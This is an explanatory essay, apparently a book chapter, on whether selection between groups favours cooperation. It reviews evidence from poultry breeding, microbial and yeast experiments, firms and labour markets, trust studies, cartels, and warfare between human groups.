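Breeding from the best individual layers can reduce egg production. Suppose that peaceful hens lay 200 eggs a year, and that an aggressive hen lays 10 more but makes each of her eight cage mates lay 5 fewer. One aggressive hen in a peaceful cage lays 210 eggs while the others lay 195 each. A breeder who compares individuals will choose her, although she lowers the cage's total by 30 eggs. If her descendants fill a cage, each lays only 170, because each gains 10 eggs from her own aggression and loses 40 to that of her neighbours.

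According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the ones that peck and cannibalise the others, so breeding from them can reduce total output. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* describes a commercial strain that laid significantly more eggs after more than 20 years of selection, but deaths linked to aggression among hens with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that breeders have responded by treating a hen's effect on her cage mates as a trait separate from her own output.

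Muir's experiment is good evidence for premises 1 and 3. It is a weaker test of premise 4, because he accepted or rejected whole cages, so a hen that laid more eggs than her cage mates was no more likely to become a parent. The hens in each cage were also related, so kin selection can explain the result as easily as group selection can.

### Bacteria that lose in every group

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) allowed selection within groups to continue. They engineered two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers make a signalling molecule that leaks out of the cell and switches on antibiotic resistance in any cell that absorbs it. Nonproducers respond to the molecule but don't make it, so they grow faster.

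The researchers mixed the strains in different proportions and grew them with the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers outgrew producers in the mixtures, but those with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled ten mixed cultures, the producers' share of the total had risen by about 10 percentage points. This is the same reversal as in the earlier example with two groups of ten.

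Chuang and colleagues had set those proportions themselves, so they next tested whether chance could create large enough differences between groups. They diluted a culture containing 10% producers so that each of 288 small wells received two or three cells on average. The cells multiplied without the antibiotic and then spent 12 hours with it. The researchers then pooled all the wells and repeated the process with the mixture. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the population.

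The small number of founders made this possible. Some wells received only producers and others only nonproducers, and relatedness within a well was roughly a half, about the same as for full siblings. A founding cell's descendants made up a large part of its well, so a producer used resources to make a signal that mostly reached copies of itself. When each well had many founders, the wells were too similar for the producers to gain.

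Timing also mattered. If the cultures grow until they stop on their own, one that began with 20% producers ends up about as large as one that began with 80%. The cultures with more producers then have no advantage, but the share of producers within them has still fallen.

Selection can favour even cells that die to benefit others if groups are separated enough. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* describes an engineered strain of *E. coli* whose cells die when they meet an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks it down. Cheats benefit from the enzyme but provide none. The model behind the experiment predicts that such sacrifice can evolve when groups are strongly separated, and the researchers used an automated laboratory to grow many populations from one or two cells each.

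### From single cells to visible clusters

In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported that they had turned single-celled baker's yeast into a simple multicellular organism. Each day they let the culture stand briefly and transferred only the yeast that had sunk to the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so the procedure favoured yeast that grew in clusters.

The result was snowflake yeast, in which new cells stay attached to their parents and form branches. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces the change to the loss of a single gene, *ACE2*, and reports that it can happen in as little as seven days. Clusters took longer to appear in *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, which followed populations of baker's yeast for 19 days. They appeared only on day 19 in populations selected for settling, and never in unselected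 populations.

A snowflake cluster reproduces when a branch breaks off under mechanical strain. All the cells in the branch descend from the one at its base, so each new cluster starts out as a clone. The cluster's shape therefore protects snowflake yeast against defectors without any policing, just as starting life as a single cell protects most animals.

Ratcliff's group continued the selection, and in 2023 Ozan Bozdag and colleagues reported that some clusters had become visible to the naked eye. According to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, they were about 20,000 times larger than their ancestors and 10,000 times tougher. This took 600 daily rounds of selection, or about 3,000 generations. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits*, a later paper on the same experiment, explains that the cells became longer and their branches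 tangled together. The clusters went from weaker than gelatin to as strong as wood. The yeast also made less Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, which contributed to the new traits.

Only the lines that grew without using oxygen reached this size. The experiment applied the same rule for group survival to every line, so selection for larger groups wasn't enough to produce groups this large.

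*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compares snowflake yeast with floc yeast, whose separate cells stick together and can come from different lineages. The researchers selected 40 populations for 24 weeks, letting them grow for a day before each round of settling. By the end, floc yeast settled 12 times as fast as at the start, and snowflake yeast only 1.3 times as fast. But nearly all of floc yeast's fitness gain came from faster cell division, whereas snowflake yeast gained mainly because its groups survived settling better. Selection had acted mostly on cells in floc yeast and mostly on groups in snowflake yeast.

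### Clusters that help free riders

A cluster of identical cells can still cooperate with outsiders. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, Driscoll and Travisano (2017) put ten populations of a dairy yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, through 60 days of selection, or about 400 generations. Each day they let the yeast settle for seven minutes and kept the bottom 6.7% of the culture. All ten populations contained snowflake clusters by the tenth round. Single cells also survived in all ten until the end, whereas clusters had driven them out in the original experiment with baker's yeast.

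Clusters of the dairy yeast stick to other clusters, related or not, and form larger clumps that sink faster. Driscoll and Travisano measured the effect by adding a sugar that stops the clusters from sticking together. The treated clusters sank at 4.1 millimetres a minute, while those that could still stick together sank at 19.1.

Single cells also stick to the clumps. They divide faster than clusters do, and the clumps carry them to the bottom, where they survive the transfer. The number of single cells in the surviving sample rose by about 35% when they settled with clusters of their own species, but didn't rise when they settled alone. Clusters of baker's yeast didn't help them, so single cells need to attach to the clusters, not just be near something that sinks.

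The clustered cells would sink much more slowly if they stopped sticking to their neighbours, so they do better by cooperating with everyone than with no one. Driscoll and Travisano also ran 12-day competitions to test whether either type could drive out the other. Clusters and single cells each increased when they started at about 10% of the population. Clusters competed mainly with other clusters for space in the small sample the researchers transferred, which limited how common they could become. Premise 2 fails in this experiment because the cooperative groups succeeded without displacing the free riders.

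### When cheats destroy the group

Free riders can do more damage when a group has to stay intact. In 2003, Paul Rainey and Katrina Rainey described mats of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that form in unshaken broth. Oxygen runs short below the surface, but mutants that make large amounts of a sticky polymer can form a floating mat, where they get more oxygen. Making the polymer slowed the mutants' growth to 80% of their ancestors' rate in the first day, while oxygen was still plentiful. Later, the mat's access to air more than made up for this.

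Within five days, further mutants had appeared that no longer made the polymer. These cheats could use the oxygen at the surface without helping to hold the mat together. When the researchers grew cheats and mat builders together, cheats made up 24% of the cells in the mat by the third day. A mat with that many cheats collapsed under 79 milligrams of glass beads, while one without cheats held 432 milligrams. After the fourth day, the mats with cheats collapsed abruptly. Mats without cheats also became too heavy and sank, but gradually.

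New mat builders arose after each collapse, so cooperation didn't disappear. But the mats couldn't produce offspring mats, so a mat with few cheats couldn't outreproduce one with many. The result illustrates Dawkins's subversion from within, but it isn't evidence against selection between groups, because no such selection could occur.

Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014) gave such mats a way to reproduce. Successful mats founded new ones, which replaced mats that had failed. In one treatment, the researchers purged the cheats and founded each new mat from mat builders. In the other, they used the cheats as founders, so a mat had to produce cheats before it could reproduce, and the cheats' descendants had to turn back into mat builders before a new mat could form. A lineage that failed at either stage died out.

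The lineages that kept their cheats evolved a way to switch between the two types, and the cheats began to work as a simple germ line. The mats in these lineages became better at leaving new mats, while their cells became worse at competing as individuals. This didn't happen in the lineages that purged their cheats. A type that destroys the group under one rule of reproduction can thus become useful to it under another.

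The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* supports the case for cooperation less well, because free riders can drive whole colonies extinct. When its cells starve, they gather into a fruiting body, where a minority turn into tough spores and most of the rest die. In 2000, Gregory Velicer and colleagues reported that several strains that formed spores poorly alone produced more than their share of spores when mixed with a normal strain. Some of these strains had evolved in well-fed cultures, where cells never needed to form spores. The ability to cheat can therefore arise without selection for cheating, when a population stops using a cooperative trait and loses it.

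Driscoll and Travisano mention a related experiment with slime moulds, which also form fruiting bodies. Cheats spread and disrupted cooperation when different lineages came together, but not when the researchers made each group start from a single cell.

### Conditions that the experimenters set

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how many founders a group had, how much the groups mixed and which groups reproduced. Chuang and colleagues put two or three cells in each well and pooled the wells before slower groups could catch up. Ratcliff and colleagues let only the fastest-sinking yeast survive, a rule with no exact counterpart in nature. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, which uses the same method, stresses that the method isn't meant to copy any particular natural pressure. Selecting for fast sinking is a powerful way to select for size, which many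 natural pressures, such as predators that eat small prey, might also favour.

Goldsby and colleagues measured the effects of migration and of how often groups compete, using computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. The programs lived in 400 groups and could perform five tasks. Programs that performed the best-rewarded task copied themselves fastest within their group, but groups that performed the widest range of tasks replaced other groups. With no migration, groups evolved to perform 4.5 of the five tasks on average. When 5% of offspring moved to another group, the average fell to 3.0, and at 20% it was about 2. Holding competitions between groups a fifth as often had a smaller effect, reducing the average to 3.9.

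Selection between groups can fail even when researchers set up favourable conditions. Bashey and Lively (2009), in *Group Selection on Population Size Affects Life-History Patterns in the Entomopathogenic Nematode*, worked with tiny worms that infect and kill insects, breed inside the carcass and leave to find new hosts. As in Wade's experiment, they used strong selection, small founding groups and no migration. They ran three experiments, each with five lines selected for many emerging worms and five for few.

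After four rounds, only one of the three experiments had produced a significant difference. The worms in that experiment came from a stock that had been through eight rounds of infection in the laboratory, compared with 20 and 21 for the other two. The older stocks may have had less genetic variation left for selection to act on, though three experiments are too few to establish this.

The failures qualify a claim that supporters of group selection often make. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts how Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that selection between groups had been effective in every one, even when selection within groups opposed it. Goodnight published his review in 1997, twelve years before Bashey and Lively's results. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about group selection in nature,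 since researchers who design an experiment to detect selection between groups usually make that selection strong.

Control groups are essential for interpreting these results. Wade's lines selected for large size ended up no larger than the original colonies, so without his control colonies the selection would have looked like a failure. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, on cereal crops, acknowledges that its experiment lacked lines from the same seed in which groups were chosen at random, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the change in yield was due to selection between groups.

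*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* reports that most biologists doubt that the kind of group selection in the haystack model explains much cooperation in nature, though the debate continues. They doubt it because the conditions they drew from the model, such as small groups and little migration, seem rare. In the quail experiment, selection increased body weight about ten times as fast when the birds lived with relatives as when they lived in random groups.

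Parasites may meet some of these conditions without an experimenter. A few worms start each group inside an insect, and the carcass keeps that group apart from others while the worms breed. But worms from different carcasses can meet in the soil and infect the next insect together. How often this happens determines how closely related the members of a new group are.

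## Companies and their employees

People who expect cooperation to win cite companies almost as often as they cite bodies. They argue that employees who cooperate make their company more productive than its rivals, that customers switch to it and the rivals close, and that the market therefore selects for cooperative employees.

Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* compares a firm to a beehive and works through an example with four firms of 20 people. Colleagues meet at random. Two cooperators get 10 each, and two defectors get 5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets nothing.

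| Firm | Cooperators | Defectors | Payoff per cooperator | Payoff per defector | Total for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 20 | 0 | 10 | – | 200 |
| Green | 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 175 |
| Yellow | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 150 |
| Orange | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 125 |

The orange firm produces the least and closes, and the blue firm expands to take its place. The number of cooperators in the market rises from 50 to 65, and the number of defectors falls from 30 to 15.

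But this example doesn't account for what happens to the orange firm's 20 employees or where the blue firm finds 20 new cooperators. Suppose instead that the blue firm hires the orange firm's former employees, and that they behave as they did before. The market then still has 50 cooperators and 30 defectors, because competition has only moved the orange firm's defectors to another employer. The blue firm now employs 25 cooperators and 15 defectors, and its average payoff per person drops from 10 to about 8.1, less than the green firm's 8.75.

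The newcomers might start cooperating because of how the blue firm trains, pays and supervises them. In that case, the market selects ways of running a firm. Economists have developed this version of the analogy furthest.

### What firms pass on

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can make predictions without assuming, as they usually did then, that managers choose whatever maximises profit. He argued that managers facing an uncertain future can't know which choice that is. But only firms that make a profit survive, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers who pick roads out of Chicago at random, without knowing that only one has petrol stations. Before long, all the remaining traffic is on that road.

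Cooperative firms can prosper even if their managers don't understand why cooperation helps. But a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. If employees shirk equally everywhere, a firm full of shirkers can make a profit and survive.

A company may also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins. They toss once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. An old company may likewise have done nothing better than the many forgotten companies that started alongside it.

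In Alchian's analogy, profit corresponds to natural selection, innovation to mutation, and imitation to heredity. The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian hadn't explained how successful behaviour persists in a firm and gets copied. Winter and Richard Nelson offered an answer in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (summarised on AcaWiki). In their model, a firm's routines act as its genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as interviewing applicants or handing over a shift, and it can continue after everyone who performed it has left.

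Routines meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, though only loosely. A comparison with a body makes the differences clearer.

| | Body | Company |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | Routines, pay schemes, staff, equipment |
| How the group reproduces | A fertilised egg grows into a new body | It opens branches or sells franchises, former employees found firms, and rivals copy it |
| What the new group inherits | A complete set of genes | Whatever its founders remember, write down or can observe |
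| What happens to members when the group fails | The cells die | The employees look for other jobs |

Most successful companies grow without reproducing. A franchise chain comes closest to biological reproduction, because every outlet receives the same manual. Rivals copy each other more freely, and *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) points out that institutional knowledge passes between organisations as well as from one generation to the next. A struggling firm can therefore adopt a competitor's way of organising work and recover. Cooperation can spread this way without any firm failing, so premise 3 can hold where premise 2 doesn't.

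The biggest difference between employees and cells is that an employee who has damaged one firm can join another, while a liver cell can't leave a dying body. A reader commenting on the Fresh Economic Thinking essay doubts that companies could ethically suppress competition among their members as much as group selection requires.

Harré applies the Price equation to firms, with separate terms for selection among a firm's human employees and among its AI agents. The term for employees is hard to interpret because a defector who wins promotion gains influence but leaves no copies of himself unless colleagues imitate him or he hires people like himself. The equation applies more easily to software that a firm can copy.

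### Do markets remove badly run firms?

Suppose one bakery bakes 110 loaves per worker per day and sells them at €2, while another bakes 100 and sells them at €2.50, perhaps because it has a better location. The first takes in €220 per worker and the second €250. If wages and ingredients come to €230 per worker in both, the first bakery loses money and closes, even though its staff is more efficient.

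Studies that measure productivity by revenue would count the second bakery as more productive. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) avoided this by studying industries where they could observe quantities and prices separately. Producers that made more goods from their inputs tended to charge lower prices, while those that earned more revenue from their inputs tended to charge higher prices. Earlier studies had therefore failed to separate the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and understated both.

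The result partly supports premise 2. Inefficient producers are more likely to fail, and the effect is stronger than earlier research suggested. But firms survive by being profitable, and strong demand can keep an inefficient firm profitable. Cooperation among staff is also only one source of efficiency, and good machinery can make up for a quarrelsome workforce. A firm with no competitors may remain profitable however badly its employees work together.

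### Competition between firms and trust between people

In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (*Science Advances*, 2018), Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested cultural group selection by looking for an effect of competition on employees. According to this theory, groups with norms of cooperation outcompete other groups, and the norms spread through learning rather than genetic inheritance. Free riders always threaten such norms, so the theory predicts more cooperation where groups compete harder. The researchers treated firms as the groups and measured cooperativeness by asking people whether, on the whole, others can be trusted.

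Researchers studied 614 American workers who answered a national survey in 2004. They measured competition in each worker's industry by the share of sales that did not go to the 50 largest firms, which ranged from 1.2% for makers of chocolate from cacao beans to 87% for used-car dealers. Given the slope they found, 0.191, a worker at a used-car dealer would be about 16 percentage points more likely to trust others than a similar worker at a chocolate maker. The comparison controls for income, education and many other differences, but trusting people may choose to work in competitive industries.

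Changes in banking law provided a better test of whether competition between firms increases trust. From the 1970s onwards, American states began to admit banks from other states, at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust hardly changed for three years after a state's reform, then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate that the share of trusting people grew by 1.6 percentage points a year. In *Does Competition Increase Trust?* (Prosocial World, 2021), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts the total rise at more than 12 points after about a decade.

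The states acted in different years, so a nationwide trend can't explain the pattern. But easier credit may have made people richer as well as exposing firms to competition, and richer people tend to be more trusting. The state figures can't fully separate the effect of wealth from that of competition.

German data helped with this problem because they followed the same people between 2003 and 2013. The researchers measured an industry's concentration by adding the squares of its firms' market shares. Three equal firms give 3 × (1/3)², or 0.33, and four give 0.25. With a slope of 0.45, someone who moves from the three-firm industry to the four-firm one becomes about 4 percentage points more likely to trust others. People who moved to less competitive industries became less trusting. Higher pay doesn't explain the gains, since those who moved to more competitive industries earned slightly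 less, if anything. Their trust also hadn't been rising before they moved.

About a quarter of the 9,103 observations involved a change of industry within five years. The study could not have detected an effect without these changes, but they also indicate how easily employees move between groups.

The researchers then ran an experiment in Paris. Each player had €10 and a partner, and could pay any amount into a pool that grew by half and was then split equally between the two. Everyone changed partners after each of 19 rounds. In the competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had paid in at least as much as a rival pair. The rule changes what a selfish player should do when everyone else contributes everything:

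| Player's own contribution | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €15 | €15 |
| Nothing | €17.50 | €10 |

Without competition, the median contribution started at about €2 and fell well below €1 by the last round. With competition, it started just below €5, rose quickly and stayed above €6 until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of players in the competitive version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51% in the version without competition.

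Meeting generous rivals also made players more trusting, by as much as meeting generous partners did, even though a generous rival reduces a player's chance of being paid. Francois and colleagues conclude that players had learned something about how other people behave, and weren't just pleased to have earned more.

Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018) reports an objection from Oliver Scott Curry, who studies the evolution of morality. He argued that almost every theory of cooperation predicts that people will cooperate more when they gain more by it, so the study's results don't favour cultural group selection in particular. Tim Waring, who defended the study, replied that selection between human groups can work so fast because culture lets people change their behaviour quickly.

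Curry's objection is convincing for the experiment. No pair went out of business or founded another, and the competitive rule made contributing worthwhile for a player who expected others to contribute. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a similar experiment and also attributes the rise in contributions to the alignment of individual and group interests. The survey data are compatible with selection, since uncooperative firms may have closed or copied their rivals. But the researchers didn't track whether this happened, and managers who feared bankruptcy may have changed how they treated their staff before any firm failed.

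### Why employees cooperate without being selected for it

Most employees do their jobs because they are paid to and could lose their jobs if they didn't. This is cooperation for mutual benefit, and it can arise even if no earlier generation of uncooperative employees failed.

Wages alone don't prevent shirking when people work in teams. In 1972, Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Counting the loaded cargo doesn't show how hard each man lifted, so either could slack off and leave more of the work to the other. The team does better if somebody watches the work and can replace a member who shirks. The monitor might shirk too, so Alchian and Demsetz suggested that he should keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, because then he earns more by monitoring well.

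An owner who dismisses shirkers is policing the firm. This avoids the free-rider problem among punishers, because the owner keeps the profit from better work. But dismissed shirkers still look for work, so one firm's careful choice of staff may leave its competitors with more shirkers.

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström showed that a team can't always prevent free riding by changing how it shares its revenue. Suppose that ten partners can each work hard, at a personal cost equivalent to €60, and that each one who does so adds €100 to the firm's revenue. If all ten work hard and split the €1,000 equally, each is €40 better off after the cost of effort. But a partner who stops working saves €60 and loses only €10, a tenth of the revenue they would have added. Everyone therefore stops, and nobody earns anything. This is another public goods game in which the return on each contribution,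 once split ten ways, is less than the contribution cost.

Unequal shares don't help if nobody can see who shirked. To keep a partner working, his income must fall by at least €60 when revenue drops from €1,000 to €900. Since any of the ten might be the shirker, each partner's income must fall by that much, for a total of at least €600. But the firm has only €100 less to distribute. As long as the partners share all the revenue among themselves, they can't make the penalty large enough.

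Partners can discourage shirking by agreeing that an outsider keeps all the revenue if it falls below a target. Suppose ten partners each receive €100 if revenue reaches €1,000 and nothing if it falls short. A partner whose shirking causes a shortfall saves €60 worth of effort but loses €100, so all ten work if each expects the others to. Competition had a similar effect in the Paris experiment, where a pair that contributed less than its rivals lost its whole pool.

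The arrangement has weaknesses. If one partner is ill, all ten go unpaid. If the partners expect somebody to shirk, none of them has a reason to work. The outsider gains €900 if exactly one partner shirks, and could profitably offer someone €50 to do so, which is more than the €40 an honest partner keeps after the cost of his effort. Firms can often do better by observing individual work, although they then need someone to do it.

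### Promotion contests and sabotage

Managers who can't measure exactly how much each employee produces may still be able to tell who produced more and promote that person. In 1989, the economist Edward Lazear pointed out that an employee can win the promotion by doing better work or by making a colleague's work worse.

Suppose two equally good employees compete for a promotion worth €20,000. An extra week of hard work raises an employee's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and so does a week of withholding information from the other. Either is therefore worth €1,000 to him. If the extra effort is as bad for him as losing €100, and the risk that his manager discovers the sabotage is as bad as losing €300, he gains by doing both. When both employees do the same, their chances are even again, and the firm bears the loss from the withheld information.

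If the promotion is worth only €4,000, raising the chance of getting it by 5 percentage points is worth €200. Employees still benefit from working hard, but not from sabotage. Lazear concluded that a firm may do better with smaller pay differences when its employees can harm one another's work. A large prize also attracts people who are good at sabotage, so the firm has reason to look at how applicants treat colleagues as well as how much they produce.

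A manager who promotes the best individual performer may be rewarding harm to coworkers, just as a breeder who picks the best-laying hen from a shared cage may be rewarding harm to the other hens. Fresh Economic Thinking quotes a press report on Amazon, whose internal phone directory included instructions for sending secret feedback to colleagues' bosses. Employees said that colleagues often used this feedback for sabotage.

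Experiments suggest that rivalry inside a group can damage cooperation even when members can't sabotage each other. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who receives a larger amount and decides how much to give back. *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* reports that when acquaintances in the same group competed, players handed over more money but got less back. Competition between groups also led players to hand over more, but it didn't make recipients less trustworthy. Bauernschuster, Falck and Große (2010) likewise found that recipients returned less when several players competed to invest with them. They suggest that recipients saw the investments as bids, not as signs of good intentions, and so felt less need to repay them.

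Departments can face the same temptation, even when the people inside each one cooperate well. In another example from Fresh Economic Thinking, each of two departments can choose project A, which earns it 20 but costs the other department 15, or project B, which earns it 10 and costs the other nothing. Each department does better by choosing A, whatever the other does. But if both choose A, the company earns 10 in total, instead of the 20 it would earn if both chose B.

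### Firms that cooperate at others' expense

A company can also profit by harming people outside it. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Designing and installing the software took teamwork. The company sold more cars as a result, at least until investigators exposed the scheme, while other people breathed the extra pollution. Selection on profit favours this kind of teamwork as much as any other, unless courts, regulators or customers make it unprofitable.

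Firms in a cartel harm their customers by cooperating. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of €6 per unit. If they compete, the price falls to €6 and they sell 1,000 units. If they agree to charge €10, they sell only 600 units but share a profit of €2,400. Their customers lose more than the firms gain. They pay the €2,400 in higher prices and, if demand falls steadily as the price rises, also lose roughly €800 in value from the 400 units they no longer buy.

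Each firm could cheat by charging slightly less than €10, which would win it all the customers and earn it nearly €2,400 instead of €1,200. Repeated dealings can prevent this, as they do between tit-for-tat players. If the rival responds by permanently cutting its price to €6, the cheat earns nothing in later rounds. A firm that honours the agreement can expect to earn €1,200/(1 − *w*) in total, where *w* is the chance of another round, so cheating is less profitable if *w* is above one half.

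Real cartels have lasted for years on this basis. In 1996, the American food company Archer Daniels Midland pleaded guilty to conspiring with competitors to fix the prices of lysine, an animal feed additive, and citric acid, and paid a $100 million fine. Competition authorities try to break up cartels by making defection more attractive. Many waive the fine for the first member that confesses, while its partners still have to pay.

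## Competition between human groups, in history and in the laboratory

When a company fails, its employees look for other jobs, and how they behave there depends partly on how the new employer treats them. Similarly, members of a defeated clan or tribe often join another group and adopt its customs. Cultural group selection, the theory that Francois and colleagues tested on firms, holds that competition between groups spreads the customs of the successful ones in this way.

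*Cooperation, Punishment, and the Evolution of Human Institutions* (Henrich, 2006) describes several forms of this competition. A group may defeat its neighbours in war or raise more children than they do. People from other groups may also join it, or copy its members because those members seem to be doing well.

None of this requires genetic differences between the groups, which migration tends to erase. If two villages exchange 10% of their people each generation, the genetic difference between them shrinks by 20% per generation, and only about 11% of it remains after ten generations. If nine out of ten migrants adopt the customs of their new village, the difference in customs shrinks by only 2% per generation, and about 82% of it remains after ten generations.

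Researchers measure such differences by the share of all variation that lies between groups, which was 0.36 in the earlier example with two groups of ten. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, found values of 0.087 to 0.215 for the customs of four peoples in northern Kenya. The largest value in their genetic comparison data, from 27 neighbouring peoples in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was 0.002. Selection between groups therefore has far more variation to act on if people inherit cooperation as a custom than if they inherit it genetically.

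### How fast clans disappear

*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) tested premise 2 with records of warfare in New Guinea. Turchin gives its main figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. Rates for other peoples ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Typically, a clan disappeared when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

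These rates limit how fast a custom can spread. Suppose that 10% of clans have a helpful custom, that only clans without it disappear, and that the surviving clans divide to fill the gaps. At the median rate, the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. The ratio has to grow 81-fold for the custom to reach 90% of clans, which takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. At the lowest rate it takes about 6,800 years, and at the highest about 300. The 1995 paper gave a similar estimate of 500 to 1,000 years for a single custom.

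Even 600 years is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that this one custom decides which clans survive. Turchin also points out that clans in New Guinea often disappear while whole cultural groups rarely do. If a defeated clan had the same customs as the victor, its disappearance doesn't replace one custom with another. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) observe that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's customs, and that cultural group selection might not explain which ones.

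Conquest is therefore too slow to explain customs that spread within a lifetime. Imitation can spread them much faster because a group can copy another group's customs without first losing a war.

### Was war deadly enough?

The economist Samuel Bowles took up the harder case, in which people inherit altruism genetically. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), he collected estimates of deaths in war from 15 archaeological sources and eight studies of more recent hunter-gatherers. On average, war caused 14% of deaths, ranging from none at a site in Niger to 46% at one in Nubia.

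In his model, two groups sometimes fight a decisive war. The loser disappears, and the winner takes its land and splits in two. Altruists help their group win, but have fewer offspring than other members. Bowles assumed that a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60% of the time. With this assumption, altruism can spread if the altruist's net loss of fitness, as a share of average fitness, is below

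8*dF*/(1 − *F*)

where *d* is the share of deaths that war causes and *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. Bowles applied the model to three peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where genetic studies put *F* at 0.04.

| People | Deaths due to war | Largest net sacrifice that could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 1.5% |

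Bowles also gives figures about twice as large for small groups, but they include the benefit the altruist himself receives when his group wins, so part of each figure is not a net sacrifice.

The values in the table are substantial. Without war, a sacrifice of 3% would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations. But the table's values depend heavily on *F*. If *F* were 0.002, as in the Congolese data, the Murngin figure would drop from 6.9% to 0.3%. Bowles admits that nobody can measure how much altruists improved a group's chances in these wars. If the effect was half as large as he assumed, every figure in the table is twice what it should be.

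Researchers also disagree about how common prehistoric war was. Bowles lists reasons his figures may be too high. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish evidence of violence than its absence, and a skeleton with a wound doesn't always show whether the killer came from another group. But many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Army surgeons who treated arrow wounds in the American Indian Wars found that fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

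In 2013, the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. Lone individuals committed more than half of them, and almost two-thirds resulted from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal quarrels. If the distant past was similar, many violent deaths in the skeletal record had nothing to do with competition between groups. Bowles's results make it plausible that war favoured genetic altruism, but he says this doesn't mean it did.

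His model is more favourable to culture. With *F* at 0.15, about the middle of the Kenyan range, and 14% of deaths due to war, a sacrifice of up to 20% could spread if children inherited customs from their parents as they do genes. But children can also learn from more successful neighbours, so actual customs may be harder to sustain than the model suggests.

### States, armies and the word "selection"

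Turchin, Currie and colleagues modelled competition between states in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013). They simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE as a grid of farming communities that could conquer one another. Each community could gain or lose institutions that hold large societies together but take resources to maintain. War favoured these institutions, and it was most intense where cavalry and other military technology had spread from the Eurasian steppe. The model explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states arose, but only 16% without the spread of military technology.

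The fit supports the idea that war helped large states replace small ones, but other causes may produce a similar map. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) compared several explanations in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* and found that how long a region had practised agriculture also predicted where large societies developed. Distance from the steppe is only an indirect measure of war.

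A large state is also poor evidence of cooperation among its members, as the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in his 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection*. Rulers can fill their armies with conscripts, slaves and mercenaries, so an army can win without soldiers who willingly sacrifice themselves. Some of the institutions that hold an empire together may benefit its rulers at everyone else's expense.

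Pinker also argued that writers use "group selection" too loosely. Genes succeed by leaving more copies, but an empire may count as successful because it is large, rich or long-lived, even if it produces no new empires. Mutations also arise without foresight, whereas people design many of their institutions deliberately. In Pinker's view, describing the success of such groups as selection adds little to an ordinary historical account.

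Lewontin's conditions answer part of the objection, because they don't require variations to arise by chance. But they do require heredity. When a state conquers its neighbours, a historian still has to show that the conquered people adopted its customs, and that those customs contributed to the victory.

Richerson and colleagues set out the requirements more fully in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016). They ask five questions:

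- whether culture is a system of inheritance that can evolve as Darwin described;
- whether people pass on the norms behind their institutions in this way;
- whether large groups differ enough from one another;
- whether groups compete, and whether their customs affect who wins;
- whether human cooperation has features that cultural group selection explains better than its rivals do.

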